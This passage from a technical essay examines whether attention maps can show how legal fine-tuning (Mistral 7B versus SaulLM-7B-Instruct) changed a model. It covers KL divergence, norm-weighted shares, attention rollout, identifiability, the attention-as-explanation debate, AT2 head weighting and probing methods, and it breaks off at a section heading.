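Ho's maps show how attention changed between Mistral 7B and SaulLM-7B-Instruct. The main example is layer 3, head 31, on the passage about "notice of retrenchment". (BertViz counts from zero, so if Ho did too, this is the last head of the fourth layer.) In Mistral 7B, this head showed significant attention to "notice" from "was", "given" and "to". Ho suggests that this may capture an essential aspect of legal notice, that it must be served on a person, and cites a 1950 US Supreme Court decision. In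 SaulLM-7B-Instruct those connections were weaker, which Ho calls counter-productive.

Training changed this head's attention to "notice" and "of" but not to *ret*, *rench* or *ment*. Similarly, in layer 28, head 16, on the passage containing the role "Adjudicating Authority", the piece *jud* gained attention and the other pieces of the phrase did not.

Ho concluded from the maps that legal training adjusted patterns that Mistral 7B already had. Ho also concluded that the training added no patterns for legal concepts, because the changes affected only some of the tokens in "notice of retrenchment", which the people who defined the concept treat as a single unit. Ho sees this as support for a broader view that fine-tuning mainly amplifies abilities a model already has.

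Grammar offers a simpler explanation for the first head. "Notice" is the subject of "was given", and Vig lists subject–verb pairs among the relations that attention heads detect. A head that links verbs to their subjects would attend strongly to "notice" and only weakly to "retrenchment". It would treat "bunch" the same way as "notice" in "the bunch of flowers was given to the winner". If the head does this, its weaker attention after training is not a loss of legal knowledge. Running the flower sentence through both models would be a quick check.

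### Did legal training add no new patterns?

If Ho's maps show weights, they were bound to make training look like an adjustment of existing patterns. The same change in score produces a large change in weight where the general model already attended strongly and a tiny one elsewhere, and a weight near zero can't visibly fall. So even if training had altered scores evenly across the whole grid, the map would show changes mainly along the old pattern.

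The number of heads is a bigger problem. Ho may well have looked at many of the 1,024 heads, but names only two and gives no rule for choosing them. A new pattern could easily be confined to a few heads. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) studied models that can answer with or without first writing out their reasoning. An empty block of four tokens signals that they should answer directly. About 90% of the heads gave the block less than 1% of their attention. Only five to seven heads in each model gave it at least 10%, but those heads carried most of the signal. If legal training had created a new pattern in six of Mistral 7B's heads, inspecting two heads at random would miss it about 99% of the time.

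A single passage is also weak evidence of what a head does in general. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), who built a tool called *HeadVis* to study heads across large amounts of text, found that a head's behaviour on a narrow task rarely matches its behaviour across the full range of text. One head in Claude Haiku 3.5 was already known to help track the width of a line of text. They found that it also links the pieces of split words, attending from "ability" back to "interpret", and the two halves of years such as 1776. Layer 3, head 31 might also do several unrelated things, and legal training might have changed any of them.

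Ho also didn't set a rule in advance for what would count as a new pattern. Without one, almost any change can be described as an adjustment to an existing pattern, because softmax gives every visible token some weight. A usable rule might be to count a connection as new if its weight averages below 0.02 in the general model and above 0.2 in the legal one, across most test passages. Those thresholds are arbitrary, but they would allow the comparison to show either new patterns or only adjustments.

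*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) offers a rule based on importance. It estimates how much each head contributes to a model's performance before and after training, and computes:

$$E = \frac{I_{\text{after}} - I_{\text{before}}}{I_{\text{after}} + I_{\text{before}} + \varepsilon}$$

Here *I* is the head's importance, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A head that mattered only after training scores close to +1. The study mapped heads that emerged when a small mathematics model was trained further in reasoning. Reinforcement learning produced far fewer of them than training on worked examples did. So further training can make new heads important, at least for mathematics. This doesn't directly contradict Ho, because a head can become important without changing its attention pattern. In contrast, *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* reports that reinforcement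 learning changed the models through the same few heads that already carried the signal.

Finally, there is little reason for a legal concept's pattern to cover the whole span, though Ho expected it to. By the time a head in a middle layer runs, earlier heads may have gathered the phrase's meaning on one token. A map of the words alone could not have explained one case that Luger and colleagues traced. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to that "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

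This argument fits one of Ho's heads better than the other. By the time a model reaches *jud*, it has processed the letters "Adjud", which begin hardly any English words except "adjudicate" and its relatives, so *jud* could stand for the whole word. "Notice" comes before "of retrenchment", so the causal mask prevents its representation from including the later words. If the model gathered the full phrase on one token, it would most naturally do so on *ment*, where the map showed no change. The lack of change in one head doesn't show whether other heads changed. Even attention to all five tokens would not have been conclusive, because a head that attends to every long noun phrase would produce the same pattern.

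### Choosing heads and averaging maps

The most dramatic map in a study usually looks that way partly by chance. Suppose legal training had no real effect and each head's change in attention share on a passage was random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the heads were independent, the largest change among 1,024 heads would typically be about +0.03, which could be mistaken for a real effect. On new passages, the same head's expected change would be zero.

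As with tests of individual heads, the remedy is to choose heads on one set of passages and draw their maps on another. A researcher could take the ten heads with the largest changes in the first set, fix the list, and publish all ten maps from the second set, including any that show nothing interesting. Maps of randomly chosen heads would show ordinary variation. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* similarly compared its selected heads with random sets of heads, averaged over five draws.

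Maps of different passages can't be averaged directly, because the same row stands for a different word in each passage. The researcher can keep the sentence fixed and swap single phrases, so that the cells correspond, or sort the pairs of tokens into categories. Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026) used categories in *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*. They studied a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge how relevant a document is to a search query. For all 1,024 heads, they measured the share of attention on each category before and after fine-tuning, excluding the first token and averaging over 1,000 pairs of queries and documents.

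The clearest change was that document tokens attended more to the query in layers 8 to 22. Attention to rare words also rose in layers 8 to 19 and fell from layer 20 onwards, although individual heads varied a lot. Ho found a similar rise in earlier layers and fall in later ones for several legal concepts, even though this model was learning to rank search results rather than learning law. "Retrenchment" is a rare word in ordinary English, so some of Ho's pattern might reflect a general effect of fine-tuning on attention to rare words, but the models and their training differ too much to be sure.

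A legal study could use separate categories for the start marker, the first word of the concept, its last piece, the rest of the concept's span, a control span and all other words. An averaged map that includes only the rows after both spans would show whether the concept gains more attention than the control span in the legal model, and which part of the concept gains most.

### Measuring how much a whole row changed

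Difference maps are hard to compare by eye, so researchers often reduce each row to a single number, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It measures how far one set of weights departs from another. If *p* stands for the weights in one row of the general model and *q* for the same row in the legal model:

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{j \le i} p_j \ln \frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

The result is zero if the two rows are identical and positive otherwise. When training changes the scores for "given" from 2, 1 and 0 to 5, 4 and 3, the divergence is zero, as it should be. When they change to 2, 2 and 0, it is about 0.11. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) averages the divergence over all rows of a text and then over all test texts, giving one figure per head.

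The divergence depends on which model comes first in the formula. Suppose a token has 0.001 of a row's weight in the general model and 0.3 in the legal one, and the other tokens shrink in proportion. The divergence is 0.35 with the general model first, the order Li and colleagues use, but 1.46 with the legal model first, because the formula then multiplies the token's term by 0.3 instead of 0.001. Researchers looking for new patterns should therefore put the legal model first or report both figures.

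The divergence becomes infinite if *q* is zero where *p* is not, so very small weights need care. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026), which measures how far attention rows depart from an even spread, clamps its values with a small constant to keep the calculation stable. The attention sink can also dominate the result. If a head moves weight from the start marker to the other tokens in proportion to their existing weights, the divergence may be large even though those tokens' relative weights are unchanged. Excluding the marker and rescaling each row, as for the row-averaged share, removes this effect.

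KL divergence measures how much a head's attention has changed, but not in what way. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), which compares models fine-tuned on clean and on corrupted data, pairs it with a correlation between the two models' rankings of tokens by attention. If the divergence is high but the rankings are similar, the amounts of attention have changed but their order mostly hasn't. If the rankings also differ, the head now attends most to different tokens. This would make Ho's claim testable, because training that only adjusts existing patterns should leave most rankings intact. The ranking should include only tokens with appreciable weight in at least one model, because trivial changes in the order of the others would lower the correlation.

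Published figures need checking before anyone uses them for comparison. Mishra (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-like Models on Summarization Tasks*, compared GPT-2 before and after training on news summaries and reported a divergence of 0.85 for the most changed head. A separate chart shows a maximum of 0.024 for any layer. GPT-2 has twelve heads per layer and divergence is never negative, so the layer containing that head would average at least 0.07, which means the two charts can't use the same measure. The paper also names layers 5 to 8 as the most changed in one place and layers 2, 3 and 5 in another.

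The amount of attention change also varies between models. Li and colleagues found layer averages of roughly 7 to 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and between 0 and 1 in Llama-2-7B, so a figure for SaulLM-7B would be hard to interpret without a comparison figure for a model trained on non-legal text. They also estimated which components each fine-tuned model needed for its task, such as translating or answering questions. The layers whose attention changed most generally did not contain the most important components.

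## Whether attention shows what the output depends on

An attention share measures how a head divides its attention, but a model's answer depends on what the head adds to the residual stream and how later layers use it. A head can give "notice" most of its attention yet pass on almost nothing from it. Researchers have argued since 2019 about how far attention weights explain a model's output. More recent experiments have tested the link by removing text or undoing parts of a model's training.

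### What a weight leaves out

A head multiplies each token's value vector by its weight, adds up the results, and multiplies the sum by an output matrix before it joins the residual stream. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, combined the value and output matrices into one step, which gives every token a single transformed vector:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = x\, W^V W^O$$

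Here *x* is the token's vector as it enters the layer. (Some models also add a constant to the value vector.) Each token contributes its weight times its transformed vector, so a long vector can make up for a small weight. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and the residual stream has only two dimensions:

| Token | Weight | Transformed vector | Length | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
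| of | 0.8 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| notice | 0.2 | (6, 0) | 6 | 1.2 |

The head adds (0.24, 0.32) from "of" and (1.2, 0) from "notice", for an output of (1.44, 0.32). The two added vectors have lengths 0.4 and 1.2, so "notice" supplies 75% of their summed length with 20% of the attention.

The value vector's length alone doesn't show how much it contributes, because the output matrix can shrink it. If the value vector is (3, 4) and the output matrix keeps only the first number, the length drops from 5 to 3. A value vector of (0, 4) would contribute nothing. In Mistral 7B, groups of four heads share value vectors, but each head has its own part of the output matrix. Two heads in the same group can therefore add different vectors to the residual stream even when their attention weights are identical.

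*Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) found that tokens that receive little attention in GPT-2 can have much longer value vectors than others. A weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 contributes twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1.

Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT, whose tokens attend in both directions. In an average head, the standard deviation of the transformed vectors' lengths was 22% of their mean. In the most variable head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Attention weight and vector length tended to cancel out for BERT's separator marker (rank correlation −0.69) and, to a lesser extent, for commas and full stops (−0.25). For all other tokens, the correlation was only −0.06. The large systematic error therefore concerns tokens that act as attention sinks. Leaving those tokens out of the share, as Ho did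 with the start marker and punctuation, removes much of the error.

Among ordinary words, rarer words had longer transformed vectors (a correlation of 0.75), but rarity had almost no relation to attention weight (0.06). If Mistral 7B behaves similarly, "of" contributes less than its weight suggests and the pieces of "retrenchment" contribute more. An attention share doesn't reflect this difference because it is calculated from the weights alone.

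The remedy is to replace each weight in the share with the length of the weighted vector:

$$\text{norm-weighted share} = \frac{\sum_{i} \sum_{j \le i} c_j\, \lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert}{\sum_{i} \sum_{j \le i} \lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert}$$

When comparing models, an unchanged attention share doesn't rule out a change in how much a head takes from a concept, because training can change the transformed vectors without changing the attention weights. If legal training doubled the length of the vector for "notice" in the example, the word's attention share would stay at 0.20, but its norm-weighted share would rise from 0.75 to 0.86.

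The length of a contribution still doesn't show its direction. If one token contributes (1.2, 0) and another contributes (−1.2, 0), each supplies half of the total length, but the two cancel and the head adds nothing. Later layers may also respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others.

### Tracing attention through the layers

An attention head's output of length 1.5 makes little difference to a residual stream of length 100, and another head may cancel it. The stream also carries a token's own information forward even if every head gives that token a weight of zero.

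By the later layers, the vector at "notice" also contains information that earlier heads have added from other tokens. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributed to each vector in BERT. A token's contribution to its own vector fell steadily with depth but usually remained the largest, and most of the rest came from nearby words. They warn against adding up the attention to one position over several layers, since that position may hold a different mixture of information in each layer.

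Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), traces attention back to the original tokens. It averages the heads in each layer, then mixes that average half and half with a grid in which each token attends only to itself. The second half stands for the residual stream. Multiplying the resulting grids from the first layer upwards gives the rollout:

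$$\tilde{A}_l = \tfrac{1}{2} \bar{A}_l + \tfrac{1}{2} I, \qquad R_l = \tilde{A}_l R_{l-1}, \qquad R_0 = I$$

Take a two-layer model and the phrase "notice was given". These are the average weights before mixing:

| Row | notice | was | given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, "was" | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Layer 1, "given" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Layer 2, "given" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

After mixing, the second layer's row for "given" assigns 0.05 to "notice", 0.05 to "was" and 0.90 to "given". The first layer's row for "given" becomes 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 for the same words, and its row for "was" assigns 0.3 to "notice". Attention from "given" in the second layer reaches "notice" directly (0.05 × 1), through "was" (0.05 × 0.3) and through "given" in the first layer (0.90 × 0.3). These add up to 0.335, although the second layer's weight on "notice" before mixing was only 0.1. Rollout can therefore detect indirect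 use of a concept that the attention share in a late layer misses.

Attention rollout works less well in a model with a causal mask. Mistral 7B's start marker can attend only to itself, so any weight that reaches it stays there. If half of the attention in every layer goes to the marker, mixing in the residual connection reduces that share to a quarter, and after 32 layers only 0.75³², or about 0.01%, is left for all other tokens combined. Removing the marker gives the same advantage to the first real word. A legal study would have to put evenly spread attention through the same multiplication and use the result as its chance baseline. Rollout also treats all heads in a layer as equally important and leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward networks.

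### When different weights give the same output

Sometimes a head's attention weights could be quite different without changing its output. Suppose three tokens have transformed vectors of one number each: 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 give an output of 2, as do weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, or 0, 1 and 0. If the middle token is the legal concept, its share of the attention could be 0.5, 0 or 1 with the same output.

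Brunner and colleagues call weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely, and they proved that in long texts it doesn't. If value vectors have *d* numbers, alternative weights have to satisfy *d* equations to reproduce the output, and one more to sum to one. With *n* visible tokens, this leaves

$$\text{free directions} \ge n - d - 1$$

in which the weights can change. Softmax makes every weight positive, so a small enough change in any of these directions keeps them all positive. Once *n* is larger than *d* + 1, there are infinitely many alternatives.

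The proof does not cover short passages. BERT's value vectors have 64 numbers, and Mistral 7B's have 128. Because of the causal mask, the proof starts to apply in Mistral 7B only at the 130th row. In a 200-token passage, the last row has at least 71 free directions. In a passage of 128 tokens or fewer, the formula guarantees none. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) likewise states that weights are identifiable when the text is no longer than the value vector.

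Repeated words are an exception. In Mistral 7B, position affects queries and keys but not values, so in the first layer two occurrences of "notice" have identical value vectors. Moving attention weight from one to the other would not change a head's output in that layer. If only one of them is in the marked span, different shares of attention on the span can produce the same head output, even in a passage of ten tokens.

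For long texts, Brunner and colleagues calculated "effective attention", which removes the component of the weights that has no effect on the output. In BERT, effective and raw attention were identical below 64 tokens and diverged as texts grew longer. Raw attention peaked on the separator marker in the middle layers and on punctuation in the last layers, but effective attention did not. Because effective weights can be negative, a share of effective attention is hard to interpret. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes an alternative that is also unique, but whose weights are positive and sum to one.

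Attention shares are exact despite non-identifiability, because a researcher reads the weights directly from the model and doesn't have to infer them from the output. For long passages, however, non-identifiability means that a difference in weights may not change what the head adds.

### The debate over attention as explanation

The best-known dispute about attention concerned an older kind of model. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that process a text word by word in both directions and produce a vector for each word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these vectors, and the model makes its prediction from that average. Jain and Wallace asked whether the weights were a faithful explanation, meaning that they showed what the prediction depended on.

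They first compared each word's weight with two other measures of its importance. One was the gradient, which measures how much a small change to the word would alter the prediction. The other was the effect of leaving the word out. The table gives the average agreement for some of their tasks, measured by Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The last column is for a much simpler model that processes each word separately.

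| Task | BiLSTM, gradient | BiLSTM, leaving out | Simple model, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Posts about baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Hospital notes on diabetic patients | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Questions that need two facts (bAbI) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM does worse because each of its vectors can contain information from the whole text. The attention weight on the vector for "waste" is then only partly a weight on the word itself.

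Next they changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the model fixed. Shuffling the weights 100 times often made little difference to the prediction, even when one word had held most of the attention. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but moved the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For many texts, they found weights close to the maximum possible difference. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", yet the model's score was 0.01 both times. They argued that the two words could not both be responsible for the score. The main exception was the data on patients with diabetes, where a few telling words determined the prediction and changing the weights did change it.

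Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but raised two objections to the altered weights. First, a trained model computes its weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network, so weights inserted by hand for each text don't belong to any real model. Second, if several sets of weights lead to the same prediction, the original set can still be one of several valid explanations. Jain and Wallace acknowledge in their paper that a model's own attention parameters might be unlikely to produce the altered weights. On the second point, they hold that a model with several plausible explanations should highlight all of them.

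Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran four tests on the same kind of model. In one, they gave every word equal weight to find out whether the models needed attention. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for news topics. They concluded that attention can't explain a prediction that doesn't need it, and dropped two news datasets that Jain and Wallace had used.

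Another test measured how much attention weights ordinarily vary by training eight models that differed only in their random starting values. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much between these models that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights looked less remarkable.

The third test trained a second model to match the first one's predictions while attending to different words, which answered the objection about inserted weights. The two models' predictions differed by 1.4 to 3.6 percentage points on average, and their attention differed by 0.41 to 0.51 on a scale with a maximum of 0.69. These attention differences were smaller than in Jain and Wallace's search, but the test showed that real models can make similar predictions with misleadingly different attention.

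Finally, to test whether the weights were useful outside the network that produced them, they passed the weights to a simple model that processed each word separately. The table gives the simple model's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
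| The original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| The model trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights worked better than those the simple model learned, so they contained information about which words mattered. The weights of the deliberately different model did much worse on three of the four tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can provide a plausible explanation of a prediction, but that their results caution against treating it as the one faithful explanation.

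Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, argue that the dispute is about the wrong tool. Developers who want to know which input words a prediction depended on already have methods designed for that purpose. One multiplies each word's vector by its gradient, and another removes words one at a time. These methods usually cover the whole path from input to output, whereas attention weights describe a single point along it, where each vector may already mix information from several words. Bastings and Filippova answer the defence that attention takes little computation to obtain by saying that a gradient takes one line of code and one extra pass through the model.

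They concede that the alternatives also have faults. A text with a word missing may be unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction can change because the text is odd rather than because the word was important. Some gradient methods are unreliable, and a list of word scores can't fully explain a complex model. They also defend research into what attention heads do, as long as nobody presents it as a measure of how important each word was.

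The experiments apply only partly to Mistral 7B. A BiLSTM classifier has one attention layer, just before its prediction, and often doesn't need it. Mistral 7B has 1,024 heads and can bring in information from other tokens only through attention. Bastings and Filippova mention evidence that equal weights badly damage translation models, which rely more on attention. But the mixing that Jain and Wallace blamed for their weak correlations also happens in every layer of Mistral 7B. Bastings and Filippova also describe a method that trains models to put little weight on chosen words while still relying on them. A fall in the share for "notice of retrenchment" therefore does not prove that a model has stopped using the phrase.

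### Learning which heads to trust

With 1,024 heads, a researcher has to decide how much each one should count. The usual shortcut is to average them. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, instead learned a coefficient for each head from experiments in which they removed text. They call the method AT2, and it works in three steps:

1. Let the model respond to each of 2,000 training prompts.
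2. For each prompt, hide about half of the tokens at random and record how likely the model is to produce the same sentence in its response. Repeat this 32 times.
3. Find the coefficients with which the heads' attention best predicts those probabilities.

The influence of a piece of text *s* is then

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{h} \theta_h\, a_h(s)$$

where θ is the head's coefficient and *a* is the attention the head gives to *s*, averaged over the tokens of the response. That average is the unfiltered attention share of *s*, measured only from the answer. Plain averaging is the special case in which all the coefficients are equal.

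Suppose one head gives "notice" 0.6 of its attention and "canteen" 0.1, while another gives them 0.1 and 0.7. Plain averaging ranks "canteen" first, by 0.40 to 0.35. If removing text shows that the first head is a much better guide to what the output depends on, and the coefficients are 0.9 and 0.1, "notice" ranks first, by 0.55 to 0.16.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, using 400 new examples from each of six datasets.

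One test removed the five pieces of text with the highest scores and measured how far the probability of the response fell. The other removed random sets of text and correlated the predicted effects with the actual ones. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that AT2 consistently beat plain averaging on both tests and did about as well as a method that needs at least 32 new removals for every response. Plain averaging did especially poorly on Phi-3.5-mini, one of the models tested. AT2's coefficients start out equal, so its whole advantage over plain averaging comes from learning how much weight to give each head.

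In one example, Phi-3.5-mini had to find a player's shortest field goal in a report of an American football game. One head in layer 19 attended to the three distances, 27, 21 and 25 yards, while others attended to unrelated words. AT2 gave high scores to the words about the field goals, but plain averaging gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

Ho's layer means are plain averages of 32 heads, so a rise of 0.01 could come from heads that don't affect any answer, and it could hide a fall in the one head that does. We also can't pick out the useful heads by depth, because they were concentrated in the middle layers in Phi-3.5-mini but spread more evenly in the other two models.

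A legal study could learn separate coefficients for Mistral 7B and SaulLM-7B and compare the models' weighted scores for "notice of retrenchment". Training takes about 64,000 passes through each model. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of a single pass. Coefficients learned from general instruction data worked about as well as those learned from the task at hand, which suggests that the training prompts don't need to be about law.

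Even with good coefficients, the scores add up separate effects, so they can't represent a case in which either of two mentions of the notice would be enough and only removing both changes the answer. Attention also supports every candidate answer, so when the model writes "3 March", some heads may attend to "2 April" because it is the main alternative.

### Undoing changes in attention

AT2 tests what a finished model depends on. To find out whether the changes from fine-tuning matter, Perlman and colleagues undid them in parts of the document-ranking model they studied. The changes were easy to remove because the model was fine-tuned with LoRA, which stores the changes to each matrix separately.

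The researchers kept the attention changes from fine-tuning in only one region of the model, or removed them from only that region. Each version then ranked 100 documents, one of them relevant, for each of 50 queries. The researchers scored the rankings with NDCG, which is 1 when the relevant document always comes first. Fine-tuning had raised NDCG from 0.199 to 0.911. When only six consecutive layers kept the attention changes, the best results came from layers 10 to 18, where NDCG rose by more than 0.4 over the original model, over half of the full gain of 0.712. Removing the changes from layers 13 to 18 lowered NDCG the most.

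All of these versions kept the fine-tuned feed-forward networks, so some of the 0.4 may have come from those. This fits the finding that the improvement was almost the same whichever single layer kept its attention changes, apart from layers 14 and 29. The removal results are easier to interpret because they compare models that differ only in their attention matrices.

Perlman and colleagues then compared these results with the share changes they had measured in the same model. For every run of six layers, they correlated the change in attention to some category of tokens with the effect on ranking:

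| Attention to | Changes kept only here | Changes removed only here |
|---|---|---|
| the same word | 0.37 | −0.63 |
| rare words | 0.92 | −0.89 |
| the query, from the document | 0.71 | −0.68 |
| the same word in the query, from the document | 0.92 | −0.92 |

The signs differ because keeping useful changes improves the ranking and removing them harms it. The figures for rare words are the best evidence so far that share changes can coincide with changes that matter. These figures were still around 0.8 with runs of three or four layers.

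However, there are few independent observations. A model with 32 layers has 27 runs of six consecutive layers, but neighbouring runs share five layers, and only five runs fit without overlapping. Any two quantities that peak in the middle of the network would correlate strongly. Perlman and colleagues call the account correlational and say that attention trends alone don't establish a causal mechanism.

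The result for matching words suggests that a fall in attention share does not necessarily mean the model relies less on a category. Attention to identical words generally fell from layer 11 onwards, even though matching words are a classic sign of relevance and the model had become far better at ranking. Part of the reason is that the category counted a token attending to itself as a match, which inflated the figures for many heads. Restricting the category to matches between the document and the query raised the correlation from 0.37 to 0.92. The attention share of a legal concept has the same flaw if it includes the rows of the concept's own tokens.

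### Large changes in unimportant places

Li and colleagues instead measured how much attention changed in each layer, whatever it was directed at, and compared that with how important the layer's components were to the finished model. They fine-tuned four models (GPT-2 small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B) on six datasets, two each for judging sentiment, answering questions and translating from English to French.

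To estimate importance, they used edge attribution patching, which scores the connections between a model's components. The researchers run the model on a normal text and on a corrupted one, for example with "tedious" masked in a film review. For each connection, they multiply the difference in activation between the two runs by the gradient, which measures how strongly the model's preference for the right answer responds to that activation:

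$$S_{u \to v} = \left| \, \mathbb{E}_x \left[ \nabla_{a_v} L(x) \cdot \big( a_v(x) - a_v(x') \big) \right] \right|$$

*u* and *v* are the two components, *x* is the normal text, *x′* is the corrupted text, *a* is the activation and *L* is the preference for the right answer. If an activation changes by 2 and the gradient is 0.3, the connection's score is 0.6.

The score is an approximation, so it was checked by actually replacing activations. Corrupting the 400 highest-scoring connections reduced performance by 79% to 86%, depending on the model and task, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random connections.

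The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, while the changes in attention were spread more widely. Li and colleagues describe the size of a layer's change as weakly related to its importance, but they base this on comparing the layers' profiles and give no correlation coefficient.

The two studies measured different things, which helps explain why they seem to disagree. Li and colleagues counted every change in attention, including changes on tokens unrelated to the task. Perlman and colleagues counted only attention to categories they had reason to think relevant. The measures of importance also differ. Resetting a layer to its earlier state measures only what fine-tuning added there. But a layer can be essential to the finished model because it was already essential before fine-tuning, in which case its attention need not change.

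In legal models, a large overall change in a head's attention is therefore a poor reason to think that the head matters. A change directed at a well-defined category is more promising, but a separate test is still needed to show that it matters.

### What a share change can support

A high attention share supports the claim that one head takes much of its input from the positions of the concept tokens. If the norm-weighted share is also high, much of what the head adds to the residual stream comes from those positions. Neither figure supports the claim that the model's answer depends on the concept, because later layers may not use what the head added.

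A change in attention share is weaker evidence of what the output depends on, because neither a rise nor a fall has a fixed meaning. Ho called the drop in attention to "notice" after training counter-productive, but attention to matching words also fell in a model whose ranking improved greatly. A change in share can still identify attention heads worth testing.

To test a few heads, a researcher could give SaulLM-7B-Instruct the retrenchment provision, the facts and the question, and measure how much more likely it is to answer "3 March" than "2 April". The researcher would then run Mistral 7B on the same text and copy the chosen heads' attention weights into the corresponding heads in SaulLM-7B-Instruct, leaving everything else, including the value vectors, unchanged. If the gap between the two answers stays the same, the change in those heads' attention made no difference to this answer.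 If the gap shrinks, the researcher should repeat the swap with randomly chosen heads, because combining parts of two models can do damage by itself.

This swap largely avoids Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to invented weights, since a real model computed the weights for the same text. But it replaces each head's whole pattern, including its attention to words outside the concept. A narrower version would restore only the total weight on "notice of retrenchment" to its level in Mistral 7B and rescale the other weights in each row to fit. The result would be specific to the concept's tokens, but it would use weights that neither model had produced.

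## Testing whether a model has learned a legal concept

Swapping attention weights between models can show whether an answer depends on a few heads, but not whether the model has an internal record of a legal fact. To test that, researchers have to examine the model's activations. They can try to detect a concept in them, remove it, or change it and see whether the model's answer changes.

### Probes

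A probe multiplies each number in a model's activations by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Training sets the probe's weights and leaves the model unchanged. If passages that express a concept score higher than passages that don't, even among passages the probe was not trained on, the activations contain information about the concept.

Zhang and Ashley trained a probe for each of 26 trade-secret factors in Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 2B. Real judgments usually mix several factors, so the researchers had a language model write short passages, each built around one factor. Two other models checked the labels. The final collection had 6,992 passages with a factor and 901 without any. In a random sample of 220 passages, human labels matched the models' labels on 217. The probes used each passage's average activations at one of three depths in the model.

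The results are given as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen passage with the factor scores higher than a randomly chosen passage without it. Suppose two passages with the factor score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The passage with the factor scores higher in five of the six comparisons, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

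AUC was between 0.998 and 1.000 for every factor in every model at the best of the three depths. Zhang and Ashley chose the best depth on the test passages, which can inflate a score, but scores this high leave little room for that. The more serious problem is still that word counts alone scored almost as high.

A common safeguard for probes is a control task, which Zhang and Ashley cite but did not run. The researcher assigns labels unrelated to the concept and trains the same kind of probe on them. For example, the researcher might toss a coin for each topic and end up labelling every passage about mining "yes" and every passage about textiles "no". If the probe learns these labels as easily as the legal ones, its success on the legal ones is weak evidence of how the model organises legal information. This is a risk with Mistral 7B because its residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token,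 and a probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labels when there are only a few hundred training passages.

A control task can't rule out that a probe is detecting only vocabulary, because the vocabulary really is correlated with the factor. Ruling that out requires test passages with misleading wording. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to detect which capabilities a user's request calls for. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probes got every label right on 94% of ordinary requests, compared with 83% for a word-count classifier. On 220 requests with deceptive wording, the figures fell to 60% and 39%. The probes had clearly picked up more than vocabulary, but their accuracy still fell by about a third.

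A stricter test uses the same words in a different order. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, trained probes on sentences such as "The word dog relates to animal" to detect whether the second word was more general or more specific than the first. They then swapped the two words in each sentence and switched the labels to match. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.81 for one relation and from 0.89 to 0.65 for the other. Some of the original accuracy must have come from the words themselves, regardless of their order.

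### Sparse autoencoder features

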